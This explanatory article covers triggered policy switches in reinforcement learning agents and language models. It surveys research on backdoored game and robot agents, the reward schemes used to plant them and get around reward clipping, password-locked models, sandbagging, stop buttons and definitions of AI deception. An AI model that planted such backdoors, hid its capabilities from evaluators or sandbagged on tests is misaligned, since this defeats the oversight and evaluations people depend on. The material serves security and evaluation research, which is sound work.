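# Conditional Policy Switching in Reinforcement Learning Agents Controlled by an External Trigger

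## What is a triggered policy switch?

A triggered policy switch is a change in a trained agent's behaviour in response to an external signal, without further learning. The agent can be a game-playing program, a robot or a language model. The signal, or trigger, can be a password in a prompt, a mark in a camera image, an opponent's move or a button press. In the most studied case, the trigger switches the agent between capable behaviour and deliberately worse behaviour.

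People build these switches for very different reasons. Some want to know whether an attacker could supply a game-playing agent that loses on cue. Others lock a language model's skills behind a password, then test whether someone without the password can recover them. Roboticists have used personal keys to stop a robot from showing one person's habits to another. A robot's stop button is also a switch of this kind. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error.

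### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step in an environment, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. It observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, written π(a | o), which gives the probability of action a given observation o. At the start of training, the thermostat's policy is mostly random, and the room swings between hot and cold. Later, the thermostat might learn to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

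Training aims at the return, the total reward still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it follows a given policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures performance over the long run. When the room is cold but the heater is running, the thermostat gets no immediate reward, but the situation has high value because the room is warming up.

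An observation rarely contains the full state of the environment. A robot in a maze may see only the wall in front of it, and many places in the maze look the same, so most agents also keep some memory of what they have seen. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights. Two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, adjust the policy directly towards higher reward.

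A language model fits the scheme fairly easily. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The observation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers need no separate policy network, because the model already has a policy in the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary (typically 32,000 to 128,000). The reward tends to come late. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token earns zero until the marker that ends the response, which receives the score for the whole text. Lambert describes a coarser view, usual when the training signal comes from human preferences, in which the entire response is a single action and nothing is discounted. In both views, a password in the prompt is part of what the model observes.

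### A policy with a second input

Suppose someone adds a holiday button to the thermostat. With the button out it holds the room at 70°F, and with the button in it holds the room at 55°F. Its policy now has two inputs, the temperature and the button, and the notation becomes

π(a | o, z)

where z is the trigger. With a strong policy S and a weak policy W, the simplest switch follows S(a | o) for one value of z and W(a | o) for the other.

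Giving the trigger its own letter, z, is a convenience. One could count the button as part of the observation and say that the thermostat has a single policy with a slightly richer input, which is often how a neural network implements it. We write z separately because it selects one of a few whole ways of behaving across many situations, while an ordinary observation mainly affects the next action. The distinction is not sharp. Murphy describes goal-conditioned policies, π(a | s, g), where s is the state of the environment and g is the goal that the agent should reach. These have the same form, so a robot that fetches a cup or a plate on request is switching in this broad sense. Strong-and-weak switches are stranger because the task stays the same and only the quality of the work changes.

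Switching and learning both change an agent's behaviour, but only learning changes its weights. If the behaviour still changes when the weights are frozen and only the trigger varies, the agent is switching. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) rely on this difference in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*. When an owner retrains an ordinary robot to cook a dish a certain way, every later user gets the retrained behaviour, whereas the robot in their paper shows the personal behaviour only to someone with the right key. The switch itself is usually learned, and an agent may keep learning while people operate it, which is what causes the problems with stop buttons.

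### Agents that choose their own mode

Some agents switch policies based on a signal they generate themselves. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) gave game-playing agents an "exploit" mode, which goes after known rewards, and an "explore" mode, which tries unfamiliar things. They kept the two modes fixed and studied only when to switch between them. In "blind" switching, the agent starts exploring regardless of its situation, for example after 100 steps of exploiting or with a probability of 0.01 at each step. In "informed" switching, the agent computes a trigger from its own uncertainty. It takes the value it estimated some steps ago, then subtracts the discounted rewards received since and the discounted value of its current state. A large difference, positive or negative, means that events have not gone as forecast, and the agent starts to explore.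 An adjustable threshold keeps the switching close to a chosen average rate. Across seven Atari games, agents that explored in stretches within a game did better than agents that chose a mode at every step or kept one mode for a whole game.

In *Learning When to Switch* (Tava, 2025), the agent also learns the switching point. It navigates a maze with one policy, then switches to another once it has covered enough of the maze. It learns this threshold, between 20% and 60% coverage, from its progress and its distance to the goal. In 240 test configurations, the learned threshold outperformed both single-policy agents and a threshold fixed at 40%.

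Both systems differ from the switches discussed here because no outsider controls the trigger. Someone who controlled the environment could presumably still push an agent into exploring by arranging a few surprises, since the agent's uncertainty depends on what the environment does. But this would exploit an internal signal, whereas in a triggered switch the outside signal selects the policy directly.

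### Strong by default or weak by default

A switch can run in two directions, and the direction decides what an ordinary test reveals.

An agent may play well until a trigger makes it play badly. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built such agents for simulated contests like sumo and a race to a finish line, using a particular action by the opponent as the trigger. The intended behaviour was to follow a failing policy if triggered and a winning policy otherwise. Over 1,000 games in each environment, the agents played about as well as normal ones when no trigger appeared, and their win rate dropped by 17% to 37% when it did. Tests against ordinary opponents would measure such an agent's normal skill correctly but make it seem much more reliable than it is. More games of the same sort would not help, because the trigger would never appear in them.

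In the other arrangement, the agent performs weakly until it receives a key. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An ordinary test, run without the password, underestimates such a model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs for the task, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the skill itself. Asking a model to translate as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. This account is informal, and what counts as "reasonable" is open to argument, but it still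 follows that a test can show that a model has an ability and can never quite show that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might bring the ability out.

Which condition counts as the default depends on what testers normally do. In one variation, Greenblatt and colleagues dropped the password and trained models to be strong at math problems in English and weak at the same kind of problem in Spanish with a different notation, or the reverse. Neither language is inherently the default, so a tester working in English would call the first kind of model strong, while one working in Spanish would call it weak. Signs of a test can also serve as the trigger, which is then present in every ordinary test. A model that deliberately does badly because it detects these signs is sandbagging.

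### Who holds the trigger and who knows of it

A triggered policy switch can be secret, like a backdoor that the agent's user does not know about, or openly known, like a stop button, which works best when everyone knows where it is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats a press of the button as a signal that temporarily imposes a different policy on the agent, such as stepping back from a cliff edge or ceasing to move. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with.

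| Case | Who controls the trigger | Who knows of it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored game player (Wang and colleagues) | The opponent, through its own moves | The malicious developer, but not the user | Play to win becomes play that loses quickly |
| Password-locked language model (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Anyone who can put the password in a prompt | The people who trained the model; the tester works without the password | Imitation of a weak model becomes full performance |
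| Robot with a user key (Christie and colleagues) | The individual user | Each user knows only their own key | General behaviour becomes that user's preferred behaviour |
| Agent with a stop button (Orseau and Armstrong) | The operator, or an automatic safety rule | Designers and operators | The task policy gives way to the interruption policy |

Without a key, the robot still makes a good sandwich, just not the one a particular person likes, so it does not fit the strong-and-weak pattern. An ordinary test gives a reasonably accurate measure of its general skill and, if the method works, reveals nothing about its owners.

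### When a switch amounts to deception

A hidden switch may be called deceptive. To deceive is to cause a false belief for some purpose, but researchers disagree about how much of a mind this requires. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, require only that a system systematically cause false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth; the system need not have the false belief as a literal goal. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey with the same main title, also set intention aside. They call a signal deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver then acts sensibly on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender.

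*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) keeps intention as a condition for deception but defines it by behaviour. In its example, a defender may be strong or weak, and an attacker does best to attack only if the defender retreats. A weak defender that stands its ground gives the attacker a false belief about its strength. To test whether this bluff was intentional, the paper fixes the attacker's choice in advance so that it never attacks. If the weak defender would then have retreated honestly, it bluffed to influence the attacker, and the bluff counts as intentional.

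By that test, a password-locked model is a poor candidate for deception. Even if the tester's verdict were fixed in advance, the model would still give weak answers to prompts without the password, because training tied those answers to the password and not to anything about the tester. The backdoored sumo wrestler is an even poorer candidate, since it falls over and its opponent wins. In both cases, a person may well be deceiving someone. A developer who passes off a backdoored agent as sound causes a false belief for gain, and Greenblatt and colleagues compare AI companies that might hide their models' abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. In the stop button case, nobody believes anything false.

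Chen and colleagues also warn that uneven performance does not by itself make a system deceptive, because the cause may be a gap in ability or an unfamiliar kind of input. They do list sandbagging as deception, though, and a sandbagging model and a password-locked one can look identical from outside. One sign they use to recognise strategic behaviour is that a misleading signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, which is not the case with a plain password lock.

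The looser definition from Park and colleagues is harder to apply. If a company trained in a password lock so that its model would fool a regulator, the regulator's false belief would serve an outcome built into the training, and the model's weak answers would arguably count as deceptive. A research team could produce the same weights to check its own testing methods, without misleading anyone. The policy π(a | o, z) would be identical in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the weak answers are deceptive.

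## What must an agent contain to switch on a signal?

An agent that switches policies on a signal needs a path from the trigger to its actions. If the trigger can vanish before the agent has finished responding, the agent also needs a way to record that it appeared. Engineers can build the switch with a few lines of code outside the neural network, a network that reads the trigger as an input, a network with memory, or separate modules that the trigger turns on and off. All four can produce the same behaviour, but they differ in how easily an outsider could find the switch and in how well they handle a noisy or brief signal.

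### A branch in the code

The thermostat with a holiday button needs only an if-statement. Wang and colleagues wrote a similar branch as an intermediate step towards their backdoored wrestlers. A true-or-false variable recorded whether the trigger had appeared, and this decided which policy the program called. The branch worked perfectly, but anyone reading the program would find it and the variable, which is an advantage for a stop button and made the branch useless to an attacker. Wang and colleagues assume that users can inspect a program's structure but cannot find a switch in a network's weights, so their final agent is a recurrent network that imitates the branch.

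Code handles brief signals well, since a variable stays true until another line resets it. Noise is harder to handle. A programmer can require three positive readings in a row, which filters out flickers but also ignores a very quick press. If the signal is a graded number, the code needs a threshold. Pîslar and colleagues use an adjustable threshold because the size of their agents' uncertainty signal varies between games and can shrink as the agents' estimates improve. Adjusting a threshold to hold a target rate would be a poor rule for an outside trigger such as a stop button, because the code would register false presses when real ones were rare.

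### A trigger among the inputs

The code needs no explicit branch if the network takes the trigger as an input. The simplest method, according to *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics* (2022), is to append the signal to the observation. The network must then combine the trigger with the state, and adding their effects is not enough.

Suppose there are two states, A and B. The strong policy goes left in A and right in B, and the weak policy does the reverse. The network computes a score and goes left if it is positive and right if it is negative. If the score is a state score plus a trigger score, f(s) + g(z), the strong policy requires

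f(A) + g(strong) > 0 > f(B) + g(strong), so f(A) > f(B)

and the weak policy requires

f(A) + g(weak) < 0 < f(B) + g(weak), so f(A) < f(B).

No function f satisfies both conditions. The trigger score shifts A and B by the same amount, so the comparison between them depends only on f. A network of this kind can get at most three of the four cases right, regardless of training.

The trigger has to change what the state means for the action. Let s be +1 in state A and −1 in state B, and let z be +1 for strong and −1 for weak. Multiplying them gives the right sign every time, and so does a slightly odd-looking alternative, |s + z| − 1:

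| State | Policy | s × z | \|s + z\| − 1 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | +1 | +1 | Left |
| B | Strong | −1 | −1 | Right |
| A | Weak | −1 | −1 | Right |
| B | Weak | +1 | +1 | Left |

The alternative matters because an ordinary network can compute it with two hidden units. One unit outputs s + z when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −(s + z). The network adds the two outputs and subtracts 1. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) describes a task with the same structure, in which a context cue reverses which of two stimuli requires a response, and notes that a single-layer network cannot solve it.

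Some architectures have the multiplication built in. *FiLM* (2017) explains that appending a signal to a layer's input amounts to adding an offset to each feature, whereas a FiLM layer also lets the signal scale each feature. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) shows that a standard network that receives state and context side by side cannot represent a product exactly over a continuous range, though it can approximate one with many linear pieces. This limit doesn't matter for a trigger that is either on or off, as in the table.

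Some weak policies don't need an interaction. If the weak policy is to go right everywhere, the values f(A) = 1, f(B) = −1, g(strong) = 0 and g(weak) = −2 are enough. A trigger that freezes an agent or makes it repeat one action can work by addition alone, but one that reverses the agent's choices needs an interaction.

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, built such a switch in a small grid world. The agent normally walks to a green square and avoids a river of lava. If it sees an extra line of lava forming a cross or a "T" with the river, it walks into the lava instead. The agent's network had no memory. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

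When a trigger has its own labelled input, anyone who reads the list of inputs can see that it exists, though not necessarily what it does. The lava pattern is not listed separately because it is part of the agent's ordinary view. Ashcraft and Karra call a trigger "in-distribution" if the environment can produce it naturally, and "simple" if it cannot, like a greyed-out corner of an Atari screen. They expect in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect because detectors usually look for anomalies, but they did not test any detectors. An in-distribution trigger is also riskier for whoever planted it, since it may appear by chance in front of a user.

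A network without memory chooses each action from its current input alone. If its sensor misses a steady signal 10% of the time, the agent follows the wrong policy on about 10% of steps, and the triggered behaviour stops when the signal ends. This causes little trouble in the lava world, where the pattern stays in place and the agent can presumably see it while walking towards it. A password-locked language model avoids the problem because the password stays in the prompt while the model writes.

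### A network with memory

Things are different if the trigger appears once and then vanishes. Suppose it appears at the first step of 20% of episodes. At every later step the agent chooses between two actions, one right for triggered episodes and the other right for normal ones, and the right action pays 1. The later observations look the same in both kinds of episode, so an agent without memory must treat them the same. If it chooses the "triggered" action with probability q, its average reward per step is

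0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q.

The best choice for an agent without memory is q = 0, which ignores the trigger completely and earns 0.8. An agent that remembers whether the trigger appeared earns 1.0. Because 0.8 looks like a respectable score even though the agent has no switch, testing whether a switch works requires scoring triggered episodes separately.

The T-maze, a standard test, has the same structure, with the two directions equally likely. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version in which the agent is shown only in the first cell which way to turn at the far end of a corridor. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained agents on such a maze with PPO. In corridors of fixed length, the agent without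 memory succeeded half the time, while an agent with an LSTM, a recurrent network whose learned gates control what its memory cells store and erase, succeeded every time.

How much an agent must remember depends on what it will see later. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sees which of two sides to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then has to wait. The robot needs two bits of memory while waiting, one after the grasp and none after placing the object. If the slot will be shown again in time, the robot need not remember it. Likewise, an agent need not remember a trigger that reappears just before each decision that depends on it. Li and colleagues also point out that a policy can store information in the robot's pose. A robot that leans left after seeing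 a trigger could keep behaving as triggered even if someone wiped its network's memory.

Longer delays make this kind of memory harder to learn. On one benchmark in the same paper, none of 32 training runs learned to hold two or three bits across 100 steps. A trigger needs only one bit, which should be easier. Memory can also fade in use. Wang and colleagues put the limit for an LSTM at hundreds of steps.

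*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) showed how a one-step trigger can change the rest of an episode. Its LSTM agent crosses a grid full of holes, seeing only the cells next to it, and normally heads for the top right corner. If a coloured patch appears in its view for one step, it heads for the top left instead. On a 27 × 27 grid with 27 holes, the agent reached the top left in 99.6% of trials with the trigger.

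Without the trigger, the agent with the switch reached the correct corner on that grid in only 79.5% of trials, compared with 99.8% for a normal agent. On an empty 23 × 23 grid, it went to the wrong corner every time without a patch, because some ordinary sequence of observations had pushed its memory into the triggered state. It also missed real triggers. On a 7 × 7 grid with seven holes, it responded to the patch in just 55% of trials, perhaps because its memory had no time to settle. These grids differed from the 17 × 17 grid used in training, and Yang and colleagues suggest that more varied training would reduce the accidents. They also note that a less sensitive switch has fewer false alarms but misses more triggers.

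False alarms do more harm when an agent's memory keeps it switched. Suppose a detector misfires once in 1,000 steps on average and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. An agent without memory follows the wrong policy for about one step. An agent that stays triggered has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of switching by mistake and then following the wrong policy until the episode ends.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an OFF-trigger is possible. This would limit the damage, but the agent would need to be able to overwrite its memory as well as keep it. Shchendrigin and colleagues tested this with a chain of T-mazes in which every corridor has a new cue that cancels the last. With ten corridors of random length, up to five cells each, the LSTM agent completed every chain. Two agents with other specialised memories and one based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, completed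 none. The transformer agent's failure is weak evidence about overwriting, since it completed only about half of the single mazes too.

An agent with unreliable memory can sometimes compensate by looking at the trigger for longer or checking it again, but only while the trigger is still present. In T-maze simulations from *More Than Irrational* (2025), agents with a 40% chance of losing their memory spent longer looking at the cue, agents with a 70% chance went back to check it, and agents with no memory guessed.

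The code of an agent like Yang's doesn't look suspicious, because recurrent networks are common in tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Watching the agent's memory while it runs is more informative. Yang and colleagues found a few cells whose values shifted after the trigger and stayed shifted. When they changed those values by hand, the agent changed its destination but still avoided the holes. They found no such cells in a normal agent, though they expect other normal agents might need them, for example to make a long U-turn out of a dead end.

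### Modules behind a gate

An agent can also keep its policies in separate modules and let the trigger choose between them. In one arrangement that *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies* describes, each task has its own output "head" and a selector picks one. This works only when the signal has a few distinct values, each with its own head. Another arrangement blends the policies, which allows graded signals. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) uses several basic policies and multiplies the output of each by its own gate. With one strong and one weak policy and a gate g between 0 and 1, a simple blend is

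action = g × (strong action) + (1 − g) × (weak action).

The blend includes the necessary interaction. In the two-state example, with left as +1 and right as −1, the strong action is s and the weak action is −s, so the blend equals (2g − 1)s, the same product as in the table.

A noisy signal may leave the gate half open, which mixes the two policies, and the mixture can be worse than either one. If one policy steers a car left around a tree and the other steers right, the average drives into the tree. A selector that always picks one module avoids this, but when the signal is near the selector's threshold, a little noise can switch the agent back and forth. When a brief signal ends, the gate returns to its default unless another part of the agent stores a record of the trigger.

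Anyone with access to the architecture can see the modules and the gate, but they may have to run the modules to learn what each does. Yang and colleagues ruled out a visibly multi-task design for a hidden switch because it might arouse suspicion. A clear boundary is useful when the switch is openly known. Gradient routing, which confines chosen abilities to one part of a network, and key encoders, which translate a user's key into an input for the policy, both depend on keeping some functions apart. But the boundary need not be visible. The recurrent network in *Linking connectivity* combines two opposite rules in one set of connections, and each context cue effectively switches off the rule that does not apply.

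### Options: policies that start and stop

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) provides a standard reinforcement learning formalism for a policy that takes control for a while and then gives it back. Such a policy is called an option and has three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option can start. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition β(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, reaches for the knob and turns it, and stops once the door is open. If β were 0.1 everywhere, an option would last ten steps on average. To stop after exactly 50 steps, it would need to count them, so Sutton and colleagues also allow options whose decisions depend on everything that has happened since they started.

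Options were mainly meant to let agents plan in larger steps. In a grid of four rooms with the goal in a doorway, a planner using options that lead to doorways had accurate values for every cell after two rounds of calculation. A planner using single moves extended its accurate values by only one cell per round.

A stop button fits the definition, since the option can start when someone presses the button, follow the interruption policy, and end when they release it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists termination by an outside event among the rules in use. For Yang's agent, the option starts when the patch appears, and β is zero until the episode ends.

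An agent that uses options can also miss a brief trigger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a higher-level policy that chooses an option and normally chooses again only when that option terminates. If someone presses a button for three steps in the middle of a ten-step option, the press ends before the higher-level policy chooses again. For the agent to catch the press, the termination condition β must depend on the button too.

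Sutton and colleagues note that options for picking up an object and putting it down may require different actions in the same state, so the action depends on which option is active. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the active option as part of the agent's memory. In π(a | o, z), z can stand for the active option, whether the agent keeps it in a program variable or a few LSTM cells.

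The standard framework does not include an outsider who makes the choice. An agent normally chooses the options that bring the highest return. Sutton and colleagues also let it drop its current option at any step where choosing again has a higher value than continuing. The weak policy has a lower return on the task by design, so an agent that chose options purely for task reward would not start it when the strong policy was available, and would leave it at the first opportunity. A strong-and-weak switch therefore needs either training that gives the weak behaviour the higher return after the trigger, or someone who can impose that behaviour regardless of return, as Orseau and Armstrong's interruption operator does.

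## How is an agent trained to win normally and lose on a trigger?

To make bad play pay on a trigger, a trainer usually gives the agent two goals and lets the trigger decide which one counts.

### One objective, two problems

Suppose a share p of the training episodes carries the trigger. Training then maximises

(1 − p) × N(π) + p × T(π)

where N(π) is the policy's average return on normal episodes and T(π) is its average return on triggered episodes, under whatever reward the trainer attaches to the trigger. To get an agent that loses on cue, the trainer can use the game's ordinary reward with the sign reversed.

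The sum looks like a compromise between winning and losing, but it need not be one. If the agent can see or remember the trigger, N depends only on how it acts in normal episodes and T only on how it acts in triggered ones. Changing one half of the policy leaves the other half's score alone, so the best policy maximises each separately:

max [(1 − p) × N + p × T] = (1 − p) × max N + p × max T

Suppose a game gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the trigger reverses the signs. An agent that can win or lose at will gets +1 in every game by winning normal games and losing triggered ones, however often the trigger appears. An agent that cannot see or remember the trigger can only aim for the result that is rewarded in the more common kind of game.

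The split also requires a network that can represent both policies. When both conditions hold, any p between 0 and 1 gives the same best policy, but p still affects whether training finds it. If p is 1%, only about 100 of 10,000 training episodes give the agent practice at the triggered behaviour. Both behaviours also share one set of weights, and each update mixes the two goals in the proportions 1 − p and p. Where the goals would change a weight in opposite directions, the one with the larger share tends to prevail. Larger triggered rewards affect these updates much as a larger p would. If triggered rewards are ten times the normal size, a p of 1% has about the same influence as a p of 9% with normal rewards.

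The share of triggered episodes, p, also matters when the trigger is ambiguous. Suppose a smudge on the camera appears in half of all triggered episodes and in 5% of normal ones, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. On seeing a smudge, the agent should switch if 0.5p is greater than 0.05(1 − p), which means p above 1/11, or about 9%. An agent trained with p at 5% should therefore ignore smudges, while one trained with p at 20% should switch when it sees one.

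All of this assumes that each episode is either triggered or normal throughout. If the trigger comes and goes within an episode, the rewards on triggered steps also count towards the return of the normal steps before them. The two problems then interfere with each other, which is why several of the training methods below fail.

### Rewarding one action

The simplest triggered goal is a single action. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) trained agents on six Atari games and occasionally added a small patch to the corner of the screen. When the patch was present, the reward was +1 for a target action and −1 for any other, while rewards on all other steps were unchanged. A "weak" attacker could change only observations and rewards during training, while a "strong" attacker could also override the agent's actions. In a third, "untargeted" version, the attacker replaced the agent's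 action with a random one on triggered steps and always gave a reward of +1, so the agent learned to act more or less at random when it saw the patch.

Kiourti and colleagues wanted the agent to score about as well as a normal agent when the patch was absent and as badly as possible when it was present. They also required that the patch hardly affect a normal agent, because otherwise a trigger that blinded any player would count as a switch.

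The agents with a target action chose it 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, Kiourti and colleagues measured how many frames an agent lasted before losing a life with the patch constantly on screen. The three kinds of backdoored agent lasted 20 to 26 frames on average, and a normal agent lasted 723. Twenty frames is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so a backdoored agent typically missed the next hit. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 frames and the normal agent lasted 613.

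The patch appeared in as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, but the triggered task is very easy, since the agent only has to press one button whenever it sees the patch. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *UNIDOOR* that the triggered task is usually so much simpler than the normal one that it can dominate early training, so their method waits to train the triggered task until the agent has begun to learn the normal one.

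Ma and colleagues call this kind of switch "action-level" because each trigger produces one action. They contrast it with a "policy-level" switch, where the trigger selects a whole way of playing. An action-level switch is a crude way to weaken an agent. Always pressing the same button loses at Breakout, but it would do little harm in a game where that button is usually a good choice.

### Why fixed rewards fail in some environments

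Rewards of +1 or −1 worked well on Atari games, but Kiourti and colleagues had no proof that they would work elsewhere. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved that they don't always work, by building two small environments where giving a fixed +c for the target action on triggered steps and −c for other actions fails for any c.

In the first case, the agent ignores the trigger because doing so leads to larger rewards later. Suppose the target action gives a reward of c and ends the episode, while the other action gives a reward of −c but leads to a state that gives c on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9c. Ignoring the trigger is then worth 8c and obeying it is worth c, so an agent that maximises return learns to ignore it. For any c the trainer fixes in advance, there is some environment where the later rewards outweigh it.

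In the second environment, the agent obeys the trigger, but its normal behaviour gets worse. There is a fast route to the finish and a slow route with one extra step. A normal agent takes the fast route, but this agent learns to take the slow one even when no trigger is in sight. During training, each step has some chance β of showing the trigger and giving a bonus of c, so a longer route offers more chances to get the bonus. If finishing also gives a reward of c, the slow route is better whenever the discount factor is greater than 1 − β. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trigger only has to appear on slightly more than 1% of steps for this to happen.

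Bonuses earned on triggered steps now count towards the return of normal steps, so the share of triggered steps has changed the best normal policy here, which could not happen under the simple objective. Rathbun and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the altered reward at each step according to the agent's expected future return. On a triggered step, the adjustment cancels the future return, so the value of the situation equals the probability that the agent takes the target action. A matching correction on the step before keeps the value of normal situations unchanged. They prove that, with these adjustments, a policy is optimal on triggered steps if and only if it always takes the target action, and optimal on normal steps if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

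The proof is about optimal policies, and it assumes that triggered observations never occur naturally. A real training run may not reach an optimal policy, and the attack has to estimate the agent's expected future return from completed episodes. Even so, the attack worked in six environments, including a driving task, a robot car and a bitcoin-trading simulation. The agents took the target action 100% of the time under the trigger and earned at least 96.5% of a normal agent's return without it. The fixed-reward scheme from *TrojDRL*, without control over the agent's actions, ranged from 57.2% success on a highway-merging task to 99.8% on Breakout. In a car-racing game, it had only 73.0% success and 26.6% of the normal return.

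The 100% figures are the best results from several settings. With smaller altered rewards on the highway task, Rathbun and colleagues got success rates of only 28.5% to 33.5%. The theory guarantees that the right policy is optimal, but it doesn't specify how much tuning a given network needs to learn it.

### How reliable have these switches become?

The adjusted rewards in *SleeperNets* can grow very large, but many training programs clip rewards to a normal range. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), by the same three researchers, addresses this problem. It gives the example of an agent with two choices. The first ends the episode with no reward, and the second gives a reward of 0 now and 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second choice is worth 99. If the program clips all rewards to between 0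 and 1, an attacker who wants the agent to make the first choice can add at most 1 to that choice's reward. Forcing the agent to choose it during training doesn't help either, because that doesn't make the choice more valuable.

Clipping cut the success rate on the highway task to 1.5% for the *SleeperNets* method and 1.2% for the *TrojDRL* method, even with the trigger on 10% of training steps. Both methods still succeeded at least 99% of the time in Breakout. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is because a Breakout player can often stand still for a while without harm. In Frogger, where one wrong move can end the game, neither method reached 5% with the trigger on 0.3% of steps. Oddly, both did better with a third as many triggered steps, succeeding 44% to 46% of the time.

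Their new method avoids the limit by falsifying the agent's record of past events so that good outcomes appear to have followed the target action. It reached 100% success in five of seven environments within the clipped range. It reached 93.2% on a network-defence task and 61.6% on the highway task, with large differences between training runs.

Ma and colleagues tested reliability across a wider set of tasks by comparing only the reward rules from earlier methods, over 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. As the triggered reward rose, success on the trigger tended to rise and normal performance tended to fall. No fixed value suited every task. With rewards of +1 and −1, a simulated one-legged hopping robot responded correctly to the trigger 99.5% of the time but kept only 44% of its normal performance. In a pursuit game with several agents, the same rewards left normal performance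 intact but produced the target action about 3% of the time.

| Reward rule on triggered steps | Normal performance, average | Target action taken, average |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for the target action, −1 otherwise | 91% | 58% |
| 10 added for the target action | 75% | 74% |
| Adjusted during training (Ma and colleagues) | 94% | 85% |

Adjusting the reward during training clearly helps, but some of the results behind the 85% average are weak, and the average dropped to 68% when one agent had to learn several triggers at once.

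Rathbun, Lin and colleagues showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) that an attacker who supplies the simulator can train an agent to switch policies on a trigger without seeing or changing any rewards. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. If it obeys, the simulator carries on as though the trigger had never appeared. Random actions are bad in almost every useful task, so obeying gives the better return. They prove that if acting randomly is never part of an optimal policy, an optimal agent always obeys the trigger and still plays the original task optimally.

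On three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way took the target action 92% to 98% of the time. The earlier reward-based methods reached 0% to 66%, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to robots with continuous movements, and a better adaptation might close some of the gap. The trigger in these tasks was a separate flag in the agent's input, which is about as visible as a trigger can be, so the results show how well the training pressure works but provide little evidence of how well an agent recognises a trigger in a messy scene.

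The same team also moved trained agents onto physical robots, which they believe nobody had done before with a reinforcement learning backdoor. A small wheeled robot normally waited its turn at a crossing, but with the trigger in view it drove forward and crashed. Another robot turned sharply and dropped the ball it was delivering. The team reported these as demonstrations, without success rates over many trials. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an attacker in the real world can change only part of what a robot senses, a difficulty that simulations tend to leave out. A sign may alter the camera image while the robot's other readings stay normal, a combination the agent may never have seen in training.

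### BackdooRL: learning to lose a whole game

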